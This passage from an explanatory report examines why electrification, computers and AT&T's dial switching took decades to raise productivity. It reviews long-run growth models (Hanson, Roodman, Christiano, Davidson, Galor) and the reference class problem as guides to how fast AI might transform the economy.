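Comin and Hobijn's data selection makes adoption lags appear to shrink faster than they did. Their records stop in 2003, and they used a country only if it had more than ten years of data. They date the internet from 1983, so a country that got it after about 1993 didn't qualify, and no lag could be much longer than ten years. Only 60 countries qualified. The cut-off therefore partly explains the short lags of the newest technologies. It can't explain the whole trend, because lags were also shrinking among technologies from before 1950,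 and those records are long enough to include countries that adopted decades late.

All of this evidence is about when technologies arrive. There is less evidence on whether they also spread faster within a leading economy, because that requires data on individual users. Comin and Mestieri's handbook chapter cites one such study, from 1996, in which Michael Cox and Richard Alm found that the time a new product took to reach a quarter of its potential American users fell over the twentieth century. Most of their products were consumer goods, which a household can start using the day it buys them, whereas a factory that buys electric motors may have to rebuild before it gains much from them.

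## Why electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity

American manufacturers first drove machines with electric motors around 1883, but their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. For much of the time in between, they ran electric motors in factories laid out for steam. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' journals of the period to reconstruct how the factories changed.

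In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried power from this line shaft to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to it. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The switch made sense for small workshops, whose small steam engines wasted coal, and for mills that could bring in cheap hydroelectric power by wire. A factory with a large, efficient steam engine had little reason to switch.

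In the 1890s some manufacturers began using group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, each turning about 120 feet of shafting. Group drive let owners put related machines in one workshop, switch off workshops that weren't in use, and build factories in new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building. Running belts to those wings would have been very difficult.

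The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. With the shafts gone, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could travel overhead. The economic historians David and Wright add in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that unit drive made single-storey factories possible, where materials moved through in a line.

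The new layouts mattered far more than the energy savings. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was

$$0.25 \times 3\% = 0.75\%$$

of total cost. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but an owner who compared only coal bills would have missed most of it.

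Unit drive was slow to spread even after engineers understood its advantages. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. In 1904 toolmakers still designed most machines for belts, and many machines needed to run at varying speeds, which the cheapest motors couldn't do. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many jobs.

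Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used which system. Devine infers from engineers' debates, machine designs and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War.

### Half the power, none of the surge

The statistics on power are much better. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* lists factory horsepower by source and includes an index of output per hour worked. The growth rates below come from that index.

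| Year | Electric share of factory power | Yearly growth of output per hour over the preceding decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5 to 53 percent, while growth in output per hour slowed slightly. If the transition is considered complete once half of factory power was electric, it ended before the productivity surge began. Adoption itself was also slow. Electricity passed 10 percent of factory power soon after 1900 and had reached only 86 percent by 1939, so it took more than 35 years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

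Horsepower figures exaggerate how many machines switched to electricity in the 1920s, because unit drive required much more motor capacity for the same work. But the capacity of the old system, in which engines and water wheels drove machinery directly, did fall by about a third during the decade.

David and Wright measure the surge by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to nearly all of them. Industries that electrified more also tended to gain more output per unit of capital, as one would expect from Devine's account of the new factories.

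### The computer boom

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth then slowed further. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1 percent from 1950 to 1972.

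Paul David had already offered an explanation based on electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He compared an observer of computers in 1990 with an observer of electric motors in 1900, when electricity drove about 5 percent of factory machinery. It took roughly two more decades to reach half. The comparison implied that the productivity gains from computers were still to come.

Businesses used electricity and computers in similar ways. In the 1980s many companies bought personal computers and used them as terminals for the mainframes they already had. David and Wright liken this to group drive, in which factories added electric motors but kept their shafts and belts. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because staff had to learn new software and solve the problems it created.

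A simpler explanation is that computers were too small a part of the economy to have much effect. David cites a calculation by the economist Daniel Sichel, who multiplied the share of output that computers earned by their growth rate, much as Crafts did for steam. Between 1987 and 1993, hardware earned about 0.9 percent of output and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned about 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Together they added

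$$0.009 \times 17 + 0.007 \times 15 \approx 0.26$$

percentage points to annual growth. If Sichel is right, much of the wait would end once firms had bought enough computers. If David is right, it would end only once firms had also changed how they worked. David accepts that computers were a small share of capital, but points out that this can't explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed.

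The payoff from computers came in the second half of the 1990s, when productivity growth picked up. Output per hour was rising by nearly 2 percent a year when David wrote his later paper, but even optimistic economists were waiting to see whether the improvement would last. It continued into the 2000s and then faded. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls the end of the boom disappointingly early and suggests that the payoff lasted only about ten years.

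David's comparison was therefore right about the direction of change but a poor guide to how long the gains would last. By David and Wright's account, the electrification surge began a period of high growth that continued into the 1970s. In 1999 they warned against using the electric motor's history to predict the computer's path, since the similar numbers could be a coincidence.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) counts the computer's delay from the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, which puts the acceleration in productivity about twenty years later. Counting from the business mainframes of the late 1950s would roughly double the delay.

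### Investment that the statistics leave out

Firms usually need complementary investment in redesign, training, equipment and further inventions before they benefit from a new technology. National accounts record new buildings and machines as investment. But when employees spend a month learning a system or reorganising a department, the accounts record their wages as a cost and leave out the resulting know-how.

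Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the result in 2021 as a productivity J-curve. Measured productivity lags at first because firms are spending on assets that statisticians don't count, then jumps when those assets begin to raise output.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each producing goods worth 1 a year. For two years, 10 of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. In the third year they go back to making goods, and what they learned adds 5 a year to total output.

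| Year | Goods produced | Value of uncounted redesign | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 3 onwards | 105 | 0 | 1.05 |

If statisticians counted the redesign as output, the total would stay at 100 in the first two years instead of dipping. The later rise to 105 is real, but it is the return on an investment of 20. Statisticians who don't know about that investment see the same workers and machines producing more and conclude that the economy has become more efficient. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

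The pattern appears only if uncounted investment changes as a share of output. If 10 workers were always redesigning something, measured output would be permanently too low, but its growth rate would be about right.

A useless technology would also produce weak productivity growth, so weak growth alone isn't evidence of a J-curve. Direct evidence of hidden investment, which exists for computers, is more persuasive. In the 1990s economists found that companies seemed to earn implausibly high returns on computers. Most of the excess disappeared once they accounted for skilled staff, training and reorganisation, so those companies had probably invested much more than their computer budgets showed.

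David doubts that uncounted investment explains the whole paradox, since productivity was also disappointing in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure. Similarly, at least part of the slow productivity growth in factories during electrification was real, because many still had shafts and belts before 1919.

### AT&T and the telephone operator

A single firm's records can help show why it waited to adopt a technology, which national statistics can't. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T, which left good records. AT&T dominated American telephone service for about a century, and its operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, reached 32 percent dial service by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and finished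 the conversion only in 1978.

Unlike many companies, AT&T was huge, could raise money, understood the technology and made its own equipment, so neither scarce capital nor uncooperative suppliers can explain its delay.

Part of the early delay was technical. The automatic systems that AT&T tested in the early 1900s were no better than operators and saved little money. Machines didn't match operators on speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

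Besides connecting calls, the operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who were having trouble, so AT&T had to find other ways to do all this. It also had to rewire exchanges, replace telephones, print new directories and teach customers to dial. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only numbers, so AT&T added letters to the dial.

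After 1919 the main obstacle was that automation paid best in large markets. The number of possible connections among *n* subscribers is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the connections. With 45,000 subscribers there are about a billion. Manual switching became very complicated in big cities, while a few operators could easily handle a small town, where a machine saved much less. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that AT&T automated smaller exchanges as the equipment improved and the local markets grew.

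This explanation does not easily fit the few independent telephone companies that adopted Strowger's switch early, especially in small rural exchanges that they struggled to staff around the clock. Automation could therefore benefit some small exchanges, and part of the delay may have been due to AT&T's particular costs and equipment.

AT&T finished switching to dial service nearly ninety years after Strowger's invention. Dial service reached 60 percent about 21 years after its first installation, and the remaining 40 percent took another 38 years.

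### Wars, wages and demand

Wars and other upheavals may have shifted all these dates. The productivity surge of the 1920s followed a world war and coincided with strong investment and a sharp rise in labour costs. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The war and then new laws ended that, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to save labour just as cheap electricity became available.

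Management was also changing. In the early 1920s, Henry Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by taking control of his suppliers. Devine's longer report cites this as an example of a broader managerial revolution, which could have raised productivity even without a motor on every machine.

David and Wright accept much of this objection. They attribute the surge to both electrification and the new labour market, helped by the investment boom. They compare the United States with Britain, where industry had a poor decade because of lost export markets and an overvalued currency. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing still rose from 0.6 percent annually before the war to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and every manufacturing group produced more per unit of capital. Electrification can therefore explain a surge even where there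 was no American-style boom. But wages had jumped in Britain too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of electricity.

The oil shocks and recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s only weakly explain why computers took so long to raise productivity, since productivity growth slowed further after those events. Demand may matter more for the period after the boom. Kishtainy notes that some economists blame weak demand for slow growth in recent decades, particularly after the global financial crisis. If they are right, the boom ended partly because of wider economic conditions, not only because of computers.

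Depression and war also slowed AT&T, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider these interruptions far too short to explain a delay of several decades.

### The causes of delay

Six causes recur in these histories. The evidence for the first three is fairly direct, while the last three rest more on inference.

- Immature technology: Before 1885, most electric motors produced less than one horsepower. AT&T's trials recorded similar shortcomings in early automatic switches.
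- Cost: Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, finds that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established. For AT&T, the pattern of adoption by market size supports the same explanation.
- Redesign: Company records show what AT&T had to change, and engineers described the rebuilding of factories as it happened. For computers the evidence is less direct, because it comes mainly from comparing firms that reorganised with firms that didn't.
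- Replacement of old capital: David and Wright blame much of the slow electrification before the 1920s on factories that still worked too well to scrap. Utilities did find it easier to sell power to new plants, and one Maine shoe factory kept its line shafts until 1962. But there are no comprehensive figures on how many owners waited for this reason.
- Skills: American factories could hire high-school graduates who adapted readily to new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement. David and Wright suggest that this helped America gain more from electrification. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, make a similar argument about American universities and computers. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the effect of skills is hard to separate.
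- Rules: American utilities expanded and cut their prices after they largely escaped regulation by individual towns, but better turbines were lowering costs at the same time. AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices, yet the same regulators rewarded it for investing in equipment. The net effect of regulation on AT&T's speed is unclear.

These causes also affected one another. Cheap power from utilities made new factories more attractive, and a new factory let its owner change the layout. None of these studies estimates how many years each cause added to the delay, so a forecaster who thinks one cause is absent for AI can't simply subtract its share from forty years.

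Britain's experience suggests that some of the delay affects only the first country to adopt a technology. Britain created a national electricity board in 1926 and built most of its grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright argue that Britain progressed this quickly because it could copy a system that Americans had spent decades working out.

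## The farming and industrial revolutions as precedents for faster growth

At its peak, steam power added about 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. Forecasters who expect far more than that from AI compare it with farming and the Industrial Revolution, which made the world economy grow many times faster. Measured by world economic growth, a transition starts when the growth rate rises above its old level and ends when it settles at a new one.

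Doubling times are a convenient way to describe growth over such long periods. An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles in about 20 years, while one that grows by 0.07 percent a year takes about 1,000.

### Hanson's three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, which are long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. His revised version of May 2000 has three modes: hunting, farming and industry. An equation combines each new mode with the old one:

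$$Y = \left(x^a + y^a\right)^{1/a}$$

*Y* is world output, *x* is the contribution of the old mode and *y* is that of the new one. Each contribution grows at its own steady rate. The exponent *a* describes how far the new mode replaces the old. If *a* is 1, *Y* is the sum of the two contributions, as it would be for two separate economies. If *a* is very large, *Y* nearly equals the larger contribution, so growth jumps to the new rate once the new mode overtakes the old. If *a* is close to zero, the modes complement each other and growth changes slowly.

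A little algebra turns *a* into a transition length. The growth rate of *Y* is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, $g_x$ and $g_y$. The weight on the new mode follows a logistic curve, like the one for adoption, with a steepness of $a(g_y - g_x)$. Growth therefore goes from 10 percent to 90 percent of the way between the old rate and the new one in

$$\frac{\ln 81}{a\,(g_y - g_x)} \text{ years}$$

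The last column of the table applies this formula to Hanson's estimates.

| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | *a* | Time for growth to go from 10% to 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

Hanson interprets the high value of *a* for farming as a sign that farming mostly replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming benefited each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and farmers adopted industrial technology.

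Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth because he compares the length of each with the doubling time of the economy before it. The farming transition took 2,400 years, only about 1 percent of the time the hunting economy needed to double. The industrial transition takes 430 years, nearly half the doubling time of the farming economy. By this fit, the industrial transition is only half over. It was 10 percent complete around 1806 and won't be 90 percent complete until about 2234.

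### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

Each mode doubled far faster than the one before it:

$$\frac{224{,}000}{909} \approx 246 \qquad \frac{909}{6.3} \approx 144$$

Hanson assumed that the next step up would be about as large. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks, so the next mode would double every

$$\frac{329}{246} \approx 1.3 \text{ weeks} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{329}{144} \approx 2.3 \text{ weeks}$$

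The only economic evidence for a third transition is the previous two. Hanson adds a comparison with the largest animal brains, whose size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared, but brain size doesn't measure economic output. The two economic ratios also aren't independent, because both use the farming doubling time. If farming economies doubled every 2,000 years, the first ratio would fall to 112 and the second would rise to 317.

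Hanson's estimates of when the next mode will start vary widely. If the industrial mode multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date when industry overtakes farming moved from 2020 to 2060. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

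Even the predicted speed depends on the form of the model. A simple sum of four exponentials fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. With that version, Hanson's method gives a doubling time between under three weeks and four years for the next growth mode.

World growth has also been slower than the three-mode model implies. The model implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year in 2020, when the farming and industrial modes should have had equal weight. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. If 19 years is the true doubling time of the industrial mode, Hanson's method gives the next mode a doubling time of between four weeks and five months.

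### Why faster growth shortens the transition

The formula for transition length divides by the growth rate of the new mode, so for the same *a*, a new mode that grows a hundred times faster takes over in about a hundredth of the time. If the next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, growth would go from 10 to 90 percent of the way to the new rate in about three years if *a* is as low as it was for industry, or about six weeks if *a* is as high as it was for farming.

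Hanson illustrated the more gradual case with an example in which the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The modes also get shorter. Hunting lasted about nine doublings of world output, or two million years, and farming lasted nearly eight, or about 6,900 years. A mode that doubled output every two weeks would complete eight doublings in less than four months. Physical limits might well stop such growth, but even if output doubled only every two years, twenty doublings would take just forty years.

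In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book, Hanson offered a simpler rule, that each past transition took less time than the old economy needed to double. He estimates that the world economy now doubles in about 15 years, so he expects the next transition to take perhaps ten years or less. The rule sets only a loose upper limit. For the industrial transition, that limit was nine centuries, the doubling time of the farming economy.

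### The same record as one accelerating curve

Another way to interpret the record is as a single acceleration lasting thousands of years. In the simplest version, the growth rate *g* rises with the size of the economy:

$$g = s\,Y^{B}$$

If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is positive, each doubling is faster than the last, taking only $2^{-B}$ times as long. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so output reaches infinity on a definite date. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth.

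In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a version with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated *B* at 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about a third less time than the last. His median date for infinite output is 2047, though he doesn't take infinity literally. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could either accelerate greatly or collapse.

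Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the argument without a fitted model in *Hyperbolic growth*. He listed how long world output took to double, starting from AD 0, based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong:

| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

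Christiano argues that about half of history, measured in doublings instead of years, belongs to the rapid accelerations around the farming and industrial revolutions, so periods of acceleration would be common. He expected that within 20 to 80 years the world economy would be doubling every few years. In one illustration, a doubling ends in 2025 and the next four take ten years, five, two and one, with the last ending in 2043. He had little idea whether this sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

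The main problem with Christiano's list is its most recent part. One reader pointed out that world growth had fallen from around 6 percent a year in 1965 to about 3.5 percent, even though the economy had doubled three times since. The reader knew of no earlier period in which growth was slower after three doublings, and suggested that growth may already have peaked. Christiano replied that he had used a narrower measure of output, which is easier to compare with early figures but shows slower modern growth.

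### The break after 1900

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examines how economic growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating. He defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. In the data he uses, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, roughly a thirteenth as long. If the third had taken a thirteenth as long as the second, growth would have reached 30 percent before 1950.

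Instead, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily by about 2 percent a year since about 1900. Davidson explains both the acceleration and its end with a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, which raised output, and higher output could feed more people. Around 1880, families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Capital and technology kept growing, but without population also rising with output, they weren't enough to speed growth up.

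AI could restore the feedback loop if it can replace human labour in both production and research, because higher output could then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. The loop accelerates growth only if it is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, not counting the time needed to automate software research.

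Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until AI can do the vast majority of the tasks that slow down the rest.

The population explanation doesn't easily account for the steady growth of American income per person. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Davidson answers that the number of researchers kept rising even as ideas became harder to find. He expects growth to slow if that number stops rising and AI doesn't make up the difference.

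Davidson concludes that explosive growth and stagnation by 2100 are both plausible but far from certain. Most economists would probably put the chance of explosive growth much lower. In a survey he cites, every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year up to 2100. But they weren't shown the long-run record or asked about AI. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in modern data and, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), concluded that growth of 20 percent a year is at least a century away.

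### Whether the early data can support either pattern

Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the data show no long acceleration. It focuses on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel tested the population series up to 1700, he couldn't rule out steady growth. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates were, if anything, weakly at odds with Kremer's pattern.

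Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single change at that time fits the evidence at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

His criticism of the data also damages Hanson's model, which relies on many of the same population estimates. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had just two figures, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million people around 750,000 BC. That is a fiftyfold increase, or 5.6 doublings, in 1.25 million years:

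$$\frac{1{,}250{,}000}{5.6} \approx 223{,}000 \text{ years}$$

This is almost exactly the doubling time he reports for hunting, so his estimate for an entire growth mode depends largely on two guesses about population and the assumption that growth between them was steady. Garfinkel thinks growth within each early era was probably messy, with some rough upper limit on its speed.

In reply, Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but said that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration. The better data after 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, a pattern that three modes of steady growth fit badly. He also considers one curve a simpler explanation than three separate modes, since each mode adds numbers that a modeller can adjust to fit the past.

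Garfinkel answered that a change lasting a few centuries would also look like gradual acceleration after 1500. American crops such as potatoes and maize may have raised population in those centuries, largely independently of any long-run trend. He found the two patterns about equally plausible. The exchange doesn't settle which pattern is correct, and Garfinkel seems right that the record before 1500 can't settle it either.

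Even modern economies may not grow by a steady percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that these yearly amounts increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like a few steps than a smooth curve. However, the steps don't match Hanson's modes, since those of 1830 and 1930 both fall within what he treats as one transition.

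Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that the choice between the two patterns matters less than it seems, because extending either one gives a good chance of much faster growth this century. Both extrapolations do give that result, but both also rely on the early data that Garfinkel criticises. Karnofsky grants that if growth turned out to have accelerated little in the past, the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker and would depend more on economic theory.

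### Galor's third transition

Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, offers such a theory. In *The Third Great Transition*, a working paper released in November, he argues that AI will cause a change on the scale of the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution (Galor, 2026). His earlier research tried to explain why living standards stagnated for millennia and income per person then rose fourteen-fold in two centuries (Galor, 2025).

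In his model, AI and technology in general improve at the same rate for a long time, because advances in AI bring diminishing returns as it gets closer to the technological frontier. Productivity growth therefore stays stable, and AI seems to make little difference to it. Meanwhile, AI's absolute capability keeps rising until it can innovate without people. AI then improves itself, and the economy moves either to a much higher steady growth rate, like a new mode in Hanson's sense, or to growth that accelerates indefinitely, like the accelerating curve.

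If Galor is right, decades of steady growth aren't evidence for or against a sudden change, since growth would look equally steady if AI never reached the threshold. Galor's abstract gives no date for the threshold and no length for the transition after it. As with steam, the length would depend heavily on whether the count starts with the first useful AI or at the threshold.

Christiano describes a similar delay without a threshold. If the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth when it reaches a tenth of the economy. At that rate, growing from a thousandth of the economy to a tenth takes between six and seven doublings, or roughly 7 to 13 years, and for most of that time the effect on total growth would be too small to notice.

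### Calendar time or growth

The table shows how long the next transition would take under different assumptions. The first four rows use Hanson's fitted values, and the second pair assumes the world economy now doubles every 20 years.

| Assumption | Length |
|---|---|
| Same number of years as the farming transition | about 2,400 years |
| Same number of years as the industrial transition | about 430 years |
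| Same share of an old-economy doubling as the industrial transition | about 9 years |
| Same share of an old-economy doubling as the farming transition | under 3 months |
| Christiano's illustration, from the end of a 20-year doubling to the end of a one-year doubling | 18 years |

The same history can therefore support estimates of millennia, centuries, decades or years for the next transition. Measuring in doublings shortens the estimate but doesn't make the two past transitions look alike, since one took about 1 percent of a doubling and the other nearly half.

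One reason to still use growth as the unit is that much of an economy's equipment is new by the time the economy has doubled, so old factories delay change for less time when growth is fast. But faster growth doesn't shorten the wait for a law that takes three years to pass or a doctor who takes ten years to train. Calendar time is the better unit where delays like these determine how fast a transition happens.

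The shortest figures also depend on growth becoming at least a hundred times faster. If AI raised world growth from 3.5 to 5 percent a year, economists would consider it a historic success, but the economy would still take 14 years to double. In that case, neither the farming nor the industrial revolution would be much of a guide to how long the change took.

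## Which past cases to compare AI with

If AI raises growth only modestly, electricity is a better comparison than the Industrial Revolution. But forecasters have to choose a comparison before anyone knows how large AI's effect will be, and different choices lead to very different forecasts.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons is to reach 85. Records of smokers give one answer and records of marathon runners give another, and there are too few smokers who run marathons to estimate the probability from their records alone. Hájek argues that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of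 probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of personal belief.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with thousands of customers can benefit from these methods, but there will be only one AI transition, so they can't settle which past cases to compare it with.

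### Four classes and their forecasts

AI fits at least four classes. The table shows roughly what each suggests about timing.

| AI as | Past cases | Length they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose technology | Electricity, computers | 20 to 40 years from the first commercial product to a surge in productivity |
| Software on existing devices | Web browsers, phone apps | A few years to reach most users |
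| New workers | Educated immigrants | Weeks to years for each worker |
| A new growth mode | Farming, industry | From under 3 months to centuries, depending on the unit |

Most economic forecasters use the first class. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compares AI to electricity. Nobody uses electricity directly, so after scientists worked out the principles of electromagnetism, inventors had to create appliances, which people adopted gradually. If AI follows this path, companies still have to turn AI models into products before most of the benefits arrive.

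Software on existing devices spreads much faster than electricity did. Factories had to change before electricity did much for their productivity, whereas anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot today. According to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), 800 million to one billion people use large language models each week, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

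These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they have different end points. A billion people can use chatbots every week while national productivity hardly changes.

### Immigrants and tools

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested comparing AI with new workers in a reply to Crawford's essay. Byrnes wrote that an economy takes decades to absorb a new technology, but an educated and enterprising immigrant can find a place in it within years, months or even weeks. Such immigrants need some training on the job, but they look for opportunities themselves and work out how to use them.

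The comparison applies only to AI that can find its own way into useful work. When Byrnes made the argument in 2024, he thought no such AI existed and that building it would take a new type of learning algorithm. He wasn't predicting that the chatbots of the time would transform the economy within months.

Another reader doubted that most immigrants integrate so quickly. Many newcomers can find odd jobs within weeks, but hardly any could soon run an important trading desk at a large bank. So how long integration takes depends on how demanding the work is, for both people and AI.

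The right comparison also depends on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Artists may take decades to get the most out of new software, but their clients can switch to an image generator in minutes. One commenter who had been looking into the cost of commissioning decorative initials for a website gave up the search the same night image generators became good enough.

In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), Byrnes extends the argument to whole populations. When a human population grows, people buy and produce more of nearly everything, and goods get cheaper as producers gain experience and scale. Byrnes expects a growing population of AGIs to have the same effects. He thinks many economists miss this because they are trained to use separate intuitions for "labor" and "capital", and neither set suits AGI.

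Some economists disagree. One reply to Byrnes's essay suggests that economists can tell AGI from ordinary machinery but don't expect it to seek jobs or start businesses. It quotes Cowen's view that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity. If this reply is right, much of the dispute is about what AI will be able to do. A forecaster who compares AI to immigrants has already made a prediction about its capabilities.

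Even if the comparison with immigration is sound, it shows how long one worker takes to integrate, not how long an economy takes to change. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States before 1914, but they added only about 1 percent a year to its population of nearly 100 million. Developers can copy an AI model far faster than a country can admit people. But every copy needs computing power, so the supply of chips could limit the pace of change even if each AI worker became useful immediately.

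### Three lists of the same two centuries

Many forecasters take their cases from a published list of technological revolutions. One of the best known is by the economic historian Carlota Perez, who divides the time since the 1770s into five great surges of development. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely related innovations, usually with a cheap new input such as oil and a new infrastructure such as railways. She argues that no single technology is powerful enough to cause such a surge.

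*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) gives another list of five, based largely on the work of Robert Ayres. *The Past and Future of Work*, by the economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023), uses the common division into three industrial revolutions.

| Main change | Perez | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Schneider and Vipond |
|---|---|---|---|
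| Early mechanisation | from the 1770s | 1770–1800 | about 1750–1850 |
| Steam and railways | from the 1830s | 1825–1850 | same revolution |
| Steel and electricity | from the 1870s | 1860–1900 | about 1850–1940 |
| Mass production | from the 1910s | 1930–1950 | same revolution |
| Computing | from the 1970s | from 1980 | from about 1970 |

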